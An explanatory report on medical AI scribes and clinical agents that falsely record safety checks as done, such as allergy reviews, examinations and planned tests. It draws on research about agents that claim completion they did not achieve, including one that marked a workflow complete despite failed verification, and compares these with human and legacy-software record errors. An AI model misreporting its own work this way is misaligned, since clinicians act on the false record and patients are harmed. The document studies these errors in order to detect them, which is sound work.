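# Medical AI that reports safety checks as done when they were not: how the errors arise and how hospitals catch them

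## What it means to report falsely that a safety check was done

A safety check in medicine is a step taken before or during care to prevent harm, such as asking a patient about allergies before prescribing an antibiotic, or reading the latest potassium result before ordering more potassium. A false completion is a record or report that states or clearly implies that someone did a check when nobody did. Hospital software can now produce this error without anyone typing, because it drafts notes, places orders and reports on its own work.

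Hospitals keep notes, orders, test results and medication records in a software and database system called the electronic health record (EHR). Staff change with every shift, so many of the people who treat a patient know her mainly through this record. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, recommendations or facts about the patient when they make a decision, such as a pop-up about a drug allergy. When this software breaks without notice, clinicians may take the absence of a warning to mean that a check was passed. This error is called silent alert failure.

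An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists functions ranging from producing transcripts and summaries to filling in parts of the health record and suggesting tasks such as referrals. A clinical agent, which does more of the work itself, is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that reads from and writes to the health record in several steps through software calls. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) lists its typical jobs as retrieving laboratory results, recording vital signs, and ordering medication, tests and referrals. An agent's trajectory is the full log of one run, with the task, the calls, the system's responses and the final answer.

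The distinction between scribes and agents is already changing. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to English hospitals, NHS England predicts that scribes will come to order medicines and diagnostic tests. It also confirms that some products that only transcribe and summarise are not medical devices under current UK law. Later decisions still depend on the notes these products write.

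Sign-off, a clinician's approval of a drafted note or order, is the step between the draft and the official record. NHS England holds users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires every entry in a hospital's medical records to have a date, a time and authentication by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service.

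### How a later clinician acts on the word "done"

Margaret Hale, an invented patient, is 74 and comes to hospital with pneumonia. Years ago she had a severe reaction to penicillin. The admitting doctor asks about her breathing and her heart tablets, but then a pager goes off and they never get to allergies. An AI scribe drafts the note from the recording and fills in the template's allergy line with "Allergy check done, none known." The doctor has six other patients waiting and signs the note.

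At two in the morning, a second doctor decides that Mrs Hale needs a different antibiotic. She is asleep, so he reads the allergy line in her record instead of asking her, then orders a penicillin. The hospital's allergy alert is working, but it doesn't go off because it compares new orders with the allergies on file, and her record lists none.

A blank line would have been better for the patient, because it would have given the night doctor a reason to wake her or telephone her daughter. With the check marked "done", he had no such reason. False completion differs from most gaps in a record because, besides failing to help the next clinician, it leads him to skip a check he would otherwise have made.

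### The act, the record and the evidence

The story involves an act, a record and evidence. The act is the conversation about allergies, which did not take place. The record is the line in the note. The evidence is anything else that helps show whether the conversation took place, here the audio recording, in which nobody mentions allergies. Any of the three can exist without the others. For example, a nurse can ask about allergies in a corridor and write nothing down, which leaves an act with no record or evidence.

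The most useful evidence that a check was done is an independent trace left by the check itself, such as the timestamp a laboratory machine puts on a blood sample. Notes that merely repeat an earlier note are not independent evidence, however many are in the file.

Data standards already make some distinctions between an act and the record of it. *Resource Procedure* is part of the draft sixth release of FHIR, a standard format that hospital systems use to exchange records, maintained by the international body HL7. It has separate fields for when a procedure occurred and when someone first recorded it, and for who performed it and who recorded it. Another field marks an entry as second-hand. The status codes include "completed", "not-done" and "entered-in-error". But all of these fields are still part of the record, so a program that fills in "completed" has only made a machine-readable claim,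 which is true only if the procedure was completed.

To decide whether a check happened, one must first define the act, the patient, who must do it, and by when. For Mrs Hale, the allergy check might be that a doctor, nurse or pharmacist asks her, or someone who knows her history, about past drug reactions and gets an answer before the first dose of any antibiotic. If any of these four requirements is not met, the check was not done. Asking the woman in the next bed does not count, and neither does asking Mrs Hale an hour after the penicillin. If the hospital requires a second nurse to verify a dose, the first nurse cannot meet that requirement by verifying it twice.

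The HL7 format has a place for each of the four, but it requires only two fields, the status and the subject. An entry can therefore be technically valid with little more than "completed" and a patient's name. Without an act, performer or time, it is hard to tell what the entry means, and so hard to prove it false.

### The formal definition

The formal definition of a false report comes from research on AI agents in general. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks with something broken in them, such as a file-reading tool that did not work, and checked whether the agents admitted the failure. Because users normally see only the final report, the researchers proposed scoring each task twice, once from the steps the agent took and once from its report, and looking for cases where the report gets the higher score.

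Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, turned this into a definition of what they call agent completion unfaithfulness. Let *x* be the user's instruction, *τ* the agent's trajectory and *R* its final report. Two functions each return 0 or 1:

- φ_exec(*x*, *τ*) is 1 if the observed trajectory supports the conclusion that the agent completed the instruction as required, and 0 otherwise.
- φ_report(*x*, *R*) is 1 if the report "claims or strongly implies" completion, and 0 otherwise.

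The error occurs when φ_exec(*x*, *τ*) < φ_report(*x*, *R*). Both scores are either 0 or 1, so the execution score must be 0 and the report score 1, meaning the agent claimed work it did not do. If the scores are equal, the run is faithful. This includes runs where the agent fails and admits it, or where it cannot open the right file, uses another source and clearly discloses the switch. Xu and colleagues exclude the reverse case, where the agent does the work but does not claim it, from their scope.

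The words "strongly implies" matter in medicine because notes are terse. Clinicians will read "Lungs clear" as the result of an examination, even though the note doesn't mention one.

The definition of a false completion applies to single checks as well as whole tasks. Each check is specified by its act, patient, performer and time. A false completion occurs when the record or report states or clearly implies that the check took place, but it did not.

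Scoring each check separately catches errors that whole-task scores miss. Suppose an agent has to review Mrs Hale's allergies and then order an antibiotic. The ordering system is down, and the agent reports, "I reviewed her allergies but could not place the order." It never opened the allergy list. Under whole-task scoring, the run gets 0 for completion and 0 for reported completion, so it counts as faithful. Scoring each check shows that the allergy claim is false, and that is the part of the report the next doctor will act on.

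Reporting that a task is complete implies that every check it required was done. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, describes a non-medical example in which an agent had to add some items to a Spotify account and remove others. The agent made the additions, abandoned the removals, marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions in its report. Its statements about the additions were true, but the claim that the task was complete was false because the agent had not finished the removals.

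Xu and colleagues judge execution from the trajectory, which is reasonable for an agent whose whole job consists of software calls. Even then, the log can differ from what happened. The simulated hospital server in Ghafouri's experiments acknowledges an order without saving it, so a trajectory can show an order sent and accepted while the database holds nothing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the name "false success" for a closely related error and defines it against the actual state of the system, as when an agent reports a refund that is not in the database. For a physical examination at the bedside, neither a log nor a database is enough, because the act takes place outside the software. E(*c*) therefore has to refer to the act itself, with the evidence used to estimate it. Sometimes the evidence will not settle whether the act happened. Such an entry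 should be classed as "unsupported", and an auditor who counts every unsupported entry as false will overstate the number of false reports.

### Neighbouring errors

Several other faults resemble false completion. The table below shows how each could occur in a second check on Mrs Hale. She takes a diuretic, which can lower potassium. The hospital requires anyone ordering replacement potassium for her to read her latest potassium result first, because too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

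| What happens | Check took place | Record states or implies it | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the result; the report contains "potassium reviewed" | 0 | 1 | False completion |
| A doctor reads the result and writes nothing | 1 | 0 | Omission |
| An agent reads 3.1 and reports 4.1 | 1 | 1 | Wrong value |
| The laboratory system is down, and the report admits that the result was unavailable | 0 | 0 | Honest report of failure |
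| Nobody reads the result; the order goes ahead with no mention of it | 0 | 0 | Skipped precondition |

The two scores separate false completion from other outcomes, but they do not distinguish all of those outcomes from one another. An honest report of failure and a skipped precondition both score 0 and 0, though only the first alerts the next clinician. An entry with a wrong value scores 1 and 1, the same as a correct entry.

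Ghafouri distinguishes these errors by planting one fault at a time in correct trajectories of clinical agents. For false completion, the software deletes the call that places an order but leaves the final answer reporting that the order was placed. For a skipped precondition, it deletes the laboratory lookup but keeps the order. For a wrong value, it makes the reasoning or the answer cite a number that contradicts the system's response.

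An agent can also falsely report a check by giving a number. If it reports a potassium of 4.1 without ever looking up the result, it implies that it did. This is a false completion rather than a misreading, so it belongs in the first row of the table.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines a problem similar to the skipped precondition in AI agents generally, where an agent reaches the right result by a forbidden route, such as bypassing an authorization step. It criticizes the usual tests for scoring these agents the same as agents that followed every step. Advani points out that this "corrupt success" never overlaps with false success when the score depends on the final result, because corrupt success requires a right result and false success a wrong one. They can overlap when the claim concerns a single check. Suppose Mrs Hale's potassium is low and the agent orders a sensible dose,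 but reports "potassium reviewed" without having looked. The order is correct but the claim about the check is false, and a test of the order alone will pass this run.

A drug order placed without checking Mrs Hale's potassium is just as dangerous to her whether or not the AI falsely reports that it checked. But without the false report, the error is more likely to be caught, because a pharmacist who finds no mention of a potassium result may look for one.

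### Hard cases

Real consultations are messier than the table, and the definition has to give an answer on cases like the following, all of them invented.

The admitting doctor listens to Mrs Hale's chest with a stethoscope without speaking. The scribe, which has only the audio, drafts "Chest examined, crackles on the right." This is not a false completion, because the examination took place, but it is still a bad draft, because nothing in the audio supported it and the crackles are a guess that may be wrong. The doctor can check the sentence at sign-off, but an auditor with only the recording cannot tell whether the examination took place, because a silent examination sounds the same as none. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found that two of the three commercial scribes they audited wrote up physical examinations from telephone consultations. In those cases the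 execution score has to be 0, because a doctor cannot physically examine a patient by telephone.

An agent can also report an old check as a current one. Suppose a hospital requires a potassium result from the same day before each replacement dose. On Wednesday the agent finds only Tuesday's result and reports "today's potassium checked, 3.1." The agent did read a real result, but this is a false completion because the required check includes the date, and no check was done on Wednesday. Had the agent written "latest potassium 3.1, from Tuesday", the report would have been accurate and the doctor could have ordered a new sample. If the hospital accepted results up to 48 hours old, the agent would have done the required check, and the wrong date would count only as a wrong value. Where the hospital has no rule, the wording of the report determines how recent the result must be.

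A nurse asks Mrs Hale about allergies, but she is feverish and confused and does not reply. The nurse can honestly record "Asked about allergies, no reply", but "Allergy check done" would be a false completion because the check as specified above includes getting an answer. It would be true if the check meant only asking the question, which is a good reason to define the check by what the next clinician needs. HL7's *CodeSystem* (2019), a list of standard reasons why a value is missing, has separate codes for a source who was asked and did not know, one who was asked and declined, a question that was never asked, and a test that nobody performed. A scribe that records all of these as "none known" hides from the next clinician that the information is missing.

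The last case is the hardest. The agent orders potassium and adds no comment. Everyone in the hospital knows that someone must read the result first, so the pharmacist takes the order as a sign that someone did. An order that stands alone is better not counted as a false report, even though it misleads the pharmacist in the same way the night doctor was misled. An order is an instruction. If every order also counted as a report on all the steps that should precede it, there would be no separate category for skipped preconditions, and the count of false completions would grow to include cases in which nobody had claimed anything.

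If an order form has a box for "recent potassium reviewed" and the agent ticks it when the review was not done, the agent has falsely reported a check. Reporting a status can also falsely report a check. *DecepEval* (2026) contains a cybersecurity task whose written procedure forbids marking a workflow complete until someone has independently verified it. The agent's tool calls failed and the verification remained incomplete, but the agent had an instruction urging it to report success, and it reported the workflow as completed. Under that procedure, reporting the workflow as completed also meant reporting that the verification was done. The test for an implied check is whether a reader who knows the hospital's rules would take the entry as a report that the check took place, or would merely assume that colleagues and software had followed the rules.

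### Why intent is no part of the definition

Researchers disagree about whether to call these false reports deception. *DecepEval* and *AgentDecept* both use the term. Guo and colleagues use it too, but add that they do not mean a policy the model learned out of malice. Xu and colleagues do not use it, and they do not treat a mismatch between the agent's report and its trajectory as evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

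For patient safety, the last position, which does not require intent, is the right one. Mrs Hale would react to penicillin in the same way whether the false allergy line came from a lying doctor, a tired doctor, or an AI scribe that filled in a template with the most common phrase. A definition that required intent would leave out the tired doctor and the scribe.

Intent is also very hard to establish, even when an agent's written reasoning is available. *Trilemma* (2026), a non-medical study of agents under pressure to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, recorded 41 agents that made false claims. Only 8 of the claims were invented outright. In most cases, the agent started from something true and drew a conclusion that contradicted other evidence it had. In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent acknowledged a problem in its reasoning. In 18 of those 20, it went on to argue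 the doubt away, and in 12 it ended up treating the false claim as true. It is hard to say whether those 12 claims were lies by the end.

*Trilemma* also found that adding an instruction never to lie did not lower the rate of false claims, but the number of false claims that went unacknowledged in the reasoning rose from 9 to 16. An auditor who looked for intent in the reasoning, and so counted only acknowledged falsehoods, could have missed more false claims after the instruction was added than before.

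Because the definition leaves out intent, it covers both an AI scribe that put a stock phrase in an empty field and an agent that reported success just after its log recorded a failed lookup. The two probably need different repairs, but the question of cause can wait until someone has established that the check did not happen.

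## False records of checks made by people and by older hospital software

Long before AI drafted any notes, doctors and nurses were recording checks that nobody had done. Hospital software has also lost warnings and orders without clinicians realizing it. To tell whether AI makes the problem better or worse, we need figures for how common it was before. Such figures are scarce because someone has to observe the care and compare it with the record.

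### Doctors' notes compared with what observers saw

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 consultations at two American teaching hospitals. Observers in the room marked each step of the examination on a form, while two audio recorders captured the conversation. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. The researchers revealed its real purpose only at the end, and three of the original twelve doctors then withdrew their data.

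The researchers looked at two parts of each note. The review of systems lists the symptoms the doctor asked about, grouped by body system, such as the heart, lungs or skin. The physical examination lists what the doctor looked at, felt or listened to, and in this part the researchers tested only entries that implied a visible action. "Lungs clear to auscultation" qualified, because the doctor would have needed a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not.

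The typical note listed 14 body systems in the review of systems, while the typical recording covered 5. Recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 systems listed (38.5%), and observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 examination entries (53.2%).

Much of the gap in the review of systems comes from the statement that all other systems were negative, which doctors wrote in some form in 97 of 177 notes. The researchers counted it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored it, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. Counting it seems fair, since a later reader would assume that someone had asked the questions.

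An unconfirmed entry may still be true. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a subtle manoeuvre, and a doctor may have returned to a patient without an observer. The supervising doctor who signed each note could also edit it to reflect their own findings. But two observers who watched the same examination agreed 96.8% of the time, and inattention is unlikely to explain as many as 669 unconfirmed examination entries.

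The doctors generally did the examinations that the patient's complaint called for, and most of the unconfirmed entries were for examinations less relevant to it. For patients with stomach, bowel or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. But among patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, 4 of 38 notes on the heart and lungs described an examination that no observer saw.

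A study of nine doctors from one training programme cannot establish a rate for the whole profession. Berdahl and colleagues called for studies elsewhere but thought these were unlikely to happen, because hospitals put up barriers to this kind of observation.

### Surgical checklists compared with video

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Theatre teams are supposed to go through it aloud before anaesthesia (sign-in), before the first incision (time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (sign-out). Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared electronic checklist records with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The local version had 28 items, and one nurse ticked them all on a computer.

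According to the records, teams completed 89% of the items on average. On the video the figure was 47%. The gap varied greatly from item to item:

| Checklist item | Spoken on video at the required time | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 100% | 87% |
| Known allergies | 82% | 89% |
| Pulse oximeter working | 2% | 80% |
| Surgical site marked | 0% | 64% |
| Patient in the correct position | 0% | 96% |
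| Team members introduced | 7% | 96% |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted (operations with a sign-out only) | 42% | 100% |

These gaps overstate the number of false completions, because Møller and colleagues counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff checked the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, but did so silently. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify. Whether a tick for such a check is false depends on what the hospital means by the item. If the purpose is for the whole team to hear that the oximeter works, a silent check doesn't satisfy it.

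Other mismatches are harder to excuse. Teams did a sign-out in 36 operations, but the records show sign-outs in 42, so at least six records describe a sign-out that did not take place when it should have. The published figures also imply that in six operations the nurse ticked the allergy item though nobody had mentioned allergies at sign-in, and that in three the nurse left it blank though the team had discussed them. These errors partly cancel out, so the two percentages for allergies are close, and a hospital that compared only the totals would miss most of the errors.

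Some nurses also seem to have ticked the list in one go. In 31 of the 45 operations, nurses ticked the same 12 of the 15 sign-in items. One of these was the display of all essential scans, which the researchers heard mentioned in only one operation.

Other studies had similar findings, though with less detail. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the checklist was standard practice. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) collected 854 direct observations from ten of these hospitals and found that teams often did not fully comply with the checklist. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* and concluded that staff often documented the checklist as complete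 when it was not.

Staff at some hospitals leave checklist items blank. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of patients' charts in gynaecological surgery, found the form in 93% of charts but every item ticked in only 22%. The Copenhagen figures reflect one operating room's habits, and another hospital might have more blanks and fewer false ticks.

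### Why people record checks they did not do

Many notes begin as a template with normal findings already in every field. A doctor who examines only the abdomen then has to delete the lines about the ears, heart and nerves, and each line she overlooks becomes a false record of a check. Copying an earlier note can cause a similar error. If a doctor copies Monday's note on Tuesday and changes only the blood results, Monday's chest examination is recorded under Tuesday's date. In both cases, the doctor has to make several edits to keep the record accurate.

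Payment rules have also rewarded long notes. In 1995 the American agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began tying payment to documentation. Berdahl and colleagues urged insurers to stop rewarding long lists of symptoms and examinations.

Compulsory boxes create another incentive to record checks that were not made. If the computer will not open the next screen until someone ticks "allergies reviewed", a busy nurse has a reason to tick it even if she has not reviewed them. New York State asks emergency doctors to record each admitted patient's employment status and how the patient travels to work. *Meaningless Use* (Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues, 2023) argues that such requests make clinicians more likely to ignore the fields or enter wrong information to get through them quickly. In Copenhagen, only the theatre nurse could mark items that belonged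 to the surgeon or the anaesthetist, so the person ticking the boxes was often reporting on a colleague's work.

Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures changed the notes, but the doctors, who worked at both, behaved similarly at each. Human scribes helped with nearly every note at one hospital and none at the other. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examination entries in the notes with scribes and 52.8% in those without. The study was too small to rule out a real difference, but its results give no sign that scribes made the notes more accurate.

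### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

An alert is a rule that the software runs when a clinician opens a chart or places an order. For an alert to warn a doctor that a patient with a penicillin allergy is about to receive a penicillin, the patient's record must list the allergy, the rule's list of penicillin codes must include the new drug, the rule must be switched on, and the message must reach the doctor's screen. If any of these conditions fails, the doctor sees no warning, just as if the drug were safe. An alert about two drugs that interact can fail in the same way if the rule is missing either drug's code.

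Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced a failure of this kind at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, can damage the thyroid. The hospital's software was supposed to suggest a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The failure developed in stages:

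1. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which still looked for 40.
2. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code and would never trigger one.
3. For the first year nothing looked different, because no new patient had yet taken the drug for long enough to need the reminder.
4. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped the drug and patients with the new code took their place.
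5. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the system to colleagues, and the alert did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed it the next day.

The fault lasted more than three years, and the team found it by chance. They then graphed the daily counts for each of the hospital's 201 active alerts and looked for unusual patterns. They noticed at once that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, a test that Massachusetts law requires, had suddenly become less frequent in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued as normal, so a doctor would still have seen lead reminders on most days.

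The cause was harder to find because the hospital's manual log showed no change to the rule since 2006, and a fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the order of events. The researchers worked out from old backup tapes that someone, probably by accident, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule never fired.

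To estimate how many alerts had gone missing, Wright and colleagues fitted a simple model to the days when each alert was working:

expected alerts on day *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *w*

Here *w* is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays, *b* measures the usual growth in alerts over time, and *c* measures the drop at weekends. The estimated number of missed alerts is the total expected during the fault minus the actual total. For amiodarone, the model predicted 33,293 alerts and the software produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. For lead, the estimate was 176,708 missing alerts over 850 days. Far fewer children were affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one child in a single visit.

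A hospital can run the same comparison every day and investigate when the actual count falls well below the expected one. This would probably have caught the lead fault within days. The amiodarone fault would have been much harder to detect because the count fell slowly, and a model repeatedly refitted to recent data could have treated the fall as normal. Counting also can't reveal an alert that has never worked, since there is no earlier working period for comparison. The best remedy for those cases is to keep a few fictional patients who should trigger each alert and test them after every change. Wright and colleagues recommend testing both new and existing rules in the live system after changes and major upgrades.

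Relying on complaints works well only for alerts that fire too often. When a software upgrade at the same hospital put reminders for mammograms and smear tests on the chart of a two-month-old boy, users reported it immediately. Missing alerts are rarely reported, because doctors have no reason to notice a warning that doesn't appear. Yet of 29 physicians in charge of hospital information systems whom the researchers surveyed, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and only 6 from reviewing performance reports. All but two had experienced a malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, so the survey shows that the problem exists beyond Boston but not how common it is.

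*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later reported similar faults across organizations and record systems, often after code changes and upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine faults in how alerts handled the way a drug is given, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some produced needless alerts, and others stopped necessary ones.

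A silent alert is not quite a false completion, because the software has not displayed a result. It would be one if the software displayed "no interactions found" without having run the comparison.

### Orders that never arrived

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public hospital system, switched its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, to a new electronic record made by Cerner, which Oracle later bought. A doctor placing an order had to choose a location from a drop-down list, but some locations had no link to the service the doctor wanted. If the doctor picked one of these, the software accepted the order and appeared to send it, but put it in a list called the "unknown queue". The clinic or laboratory never received the order, and hospital staff could not see the queue.

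*The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the VA's inspector general, counted more than 11,000 such orders by June 2021: 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. Staff found the problem four days after the switch, when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled and a radiology technician reported missing orders. The next day, the company's help desk found more than 2,000 of these orders.

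Clinicians later reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 harmful events, 2 of them major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. On the department's scale, a minor event involves no injury and no extra care, so most of the 149 events injured no one. One major event involved a homeless man at risk of suicide whose psychiatrist ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks. The order went into the queue, but nobody made the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, he called a crisis line with a plan to harm himself, and a hospital admitted him.

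The department's deputy secretary disputed parts of this account. He argued that the radiology orders came from walk-in patients and should not count as unfilled, which would leave 2,512 unfilled orders. He also described the queue as an ordinary safety net for orders with mistakes. VA OIG replied that staff had to deal with every radiology order, and that the department's previous system would have warned the doctor and refused to accept an invalid order. The inspectors have the better case on the central point, because the queue could catch mistakes only if someone checked it, and the hospital's clinicians did not know it existed. Even by the department's count, 2,512 doctors' orders had gone undelivered while appearing complete.

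Fixing it took a long time. The company removed the unlinked locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. On 23 June 2022 the official in charge of the new system told inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had found 522 that morning. The two numbers may conflict less than they seem to, because the deputy secretary's letter gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone, and the 522 orders were spread across six medical centres. This also means that orders were collecting at the hospitals that adopted the system later.

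VA OIG closed its two recommendations within about seven months of the report. It recorded the recommendation to evaluate the queue and its safeguards as implemented. The other recommendation, to review why the company had not told the department about the queue, was recorded as not implemented.

### Does AI add anything new?

Given this history, one could argue that false reports from AI deserve no special attention. Written out in full, the argument runs:

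1. People often record checks that they did not do, and older software hides failed warnings and orders.
2. A false record endangers the next patient in the same way, whoever or whatever produced it.
3. Hospitals already have safeguards against such records, including sign-off, audits and reports from users.
4. False records from AI are no more frequent or harmful, no more likely to repeat across patients, and no harder for the signer to recognize.
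5. Therefore AI adds no new risk, and the existing safeguards are enough.

The claims about people, older software and the danger to the next patient are sound, but the claim about safeguards is much weaker. The amiodarone fault and the unknown queue were discovered by chance, the first when a demonstration went wrong and the second when some patients asked about their scans. If existing safeguards already miss errors like these, the fact that people also make them is a reason to improve the safeguards for everyone.

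That leaves the claim that AI is no worse in frequency, repetition or visibility, and the conclusion depends on it.

The argument is strong on frequency. Observers could not confirm nearly half of the examination entries in Berdahl's study, so an AI scribe that invented one entry in ten might well be an improvement. Critics who quote an error rate for AI without a comparable human rate have not shown that AI makes records worse. But the two rates must count the same thing. A typical note in that study had eight examination entries that observers could test. If each had a 53% chance of being confirmed, independently of the others, more than 99% of notes would contain at least one unconfirmed entry. Real entries are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but someone could still describe the same notes either as having 47% of their entries unconfirmed or as nearly all containing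 an unconfirmed entry.

Doctors and programs could also make errors equally often but cause different amounts of harm. The doctors' unconfirmed entries were mostly about parts of the body unrelated to the complaint. A program that fills gaps with whatever usually appears in a note might add a false abdominal examination as readily as a false ear examination, and the false abdominal examination would be far more dangerous for a patient with stomach pain. A fair comparison would therefore report errors in examinations relevant to the complaint separately.

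A stronger reason for concern is that software can repeat one mistake across many notes. Suppose a hospital writes 10,000 notes a month and each has a 1% chance of containing a false allergy line. If the errors are independent, the hospital can expect about 100 a month, and rarely many more than 130. Suppose instead that each month there is a 1% chance of a software fault that puts the false line in every note. The average is still 100 a month, but most months have none and about one in 100 has 10,000. Doctors' errors are not fully independent either, since colleagues share templates, and the lead alert shows that older software could already repeat one mistake thousands of times. AI can cause the same kind of failure in text that doctors used to write one note at a time. However, a hospital can also correct a shared fault for every patient at once, if somebody finds it.

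The cases differ most clearly in what the signer knew. A doctor who leaves "lungs clear" in a template without listening to the chest can recognize the error if she rereads the line, because she was in the room. She can also recognize it in a line drafted by an AI scribe, as long as she reads the draft. The Copenhagen nurse had seen some of what she ticked but probably not all of it. The doctors in Spokane could not tell from the screen that their orders had gone astray.

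A doctor who signs off a clinical agent's work is closer to the position of the doctors in Spokane. If the agent reports that it reviewed the latest potassium result, she can't check that from memory, because she wasn't there. She would have to open the log or look up the result herself. The argument that people also make false records is therefore a poor defence of agents that report on work no clinician saw. It is a reasonable reply to some criticism of AI scribes, because a doctor can compare a scribe's draft with her own memory of the visit.

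## AI scribes that record examinations, tests and consent that did not happen

A researcher can check whether a doctor did the examination in her note only by being in the room. AI scribes are easier to check, because a researcher can give several products the same consultation and compare each note with what people said. Fox and colleagues did this in the summer of 2026 with three commercial scribes, anonymised as A, B and C. They counted errors of every kind, from wrong doses to missing diagnoses. Some were false completions, where the note recorded an examination, a test or advice that the patient never received.

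### How the census counted errors

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations. In 57, real British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a public set of simulated visits to American clinics. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to audio. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two notes on each consultation, using different templates. The scribes wrote 565 notes in total.

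Language models did most of the counting:

1. Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, went through every note twelve times. On eleven passes it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a patient's account written up as an examination. On the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. Claude also rated the importance of each one, and the researchers dropped those with the lowest rating. This left 5,898.
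3. Claude and GPT-5.5, a model made by OpenAI, each read the full note and transcript for every remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible way to do so. Both kept 423 and both rejected 4,663.
4. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 candidates on which they disagreed. It kept 195.

There were 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Some findings were duplicates, because two passes could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, although a cruder method based on wording gave between 352 and 529. Duplicates don't affect the percentage of notes with findings, because each note is counted only once.

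The overall share depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for notes on the British recordings and 18.3% for notes on the scripts in which the researchers had planted details, so the planted details did not inflate the overall share.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had kept. A doctor who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. This agreement is less reassuring because the clinicians also judged all 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, which the researchers had mixed in, to be genuine errors. Either the models were very strict, or clinicians tend to agree with anything presented to them as an error. The clinicians turned down only 1 of 46 items, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

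### Acts recorded as done

Fox and colleagues sorted findings with similar descriptions into 17 groups. The two largest were errors about allergies and medication (111 findings) and invented names or sexes (93). Neither number is a count of false completions. The allergy and medication group sounds closest to Mrs Hale's case, but it combines allergy answers missing from the note with wrong doses and confused drug names. In one consultation about chest pain, the clinician asked about allergies, but the patient's answer was inaudible. Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, so the note contained an invented result for a check that had taken place.

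Six smaller groups contain acts recorded as done that were not done, or not done in the way the note implied:

| What the note recorded | Findings | Consultations | Estimated distinct errors | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical examination, in a remote consultation without one | 42 | 10 | 13 | B, C |
| A planned test, as already done | 32 | 11 | Not stated | A, B, C |
| Advice nobody gave, or answers to questions nobody asked | 20 | 8 | Not stated | B, C |
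| Options under discussion, as prescriptions or orders issued | 14 | 4 | Not stated | A, C |
| Unmeasured or garbled values, as measured vital signs | 13 | 4 | Not stated | B, C |
| A splint the clinician had decided against, as applied | 11 | 1 | 2 | A, B |

The clearest cases are the examinations written up from telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The description may be accurate, since the patient presumably gave it, but a colleague who reads it under that heading will think a clinician has seen the rash and may not ask to look at it.

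Recording planned tests as done could do more harm. In one consultation the clinician wanted an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but still had to arrange it with reception. Scribe C recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. The next doctor to read the note has a reason not to order one. She might notice that no tracing is on file, but only if she looks for it.

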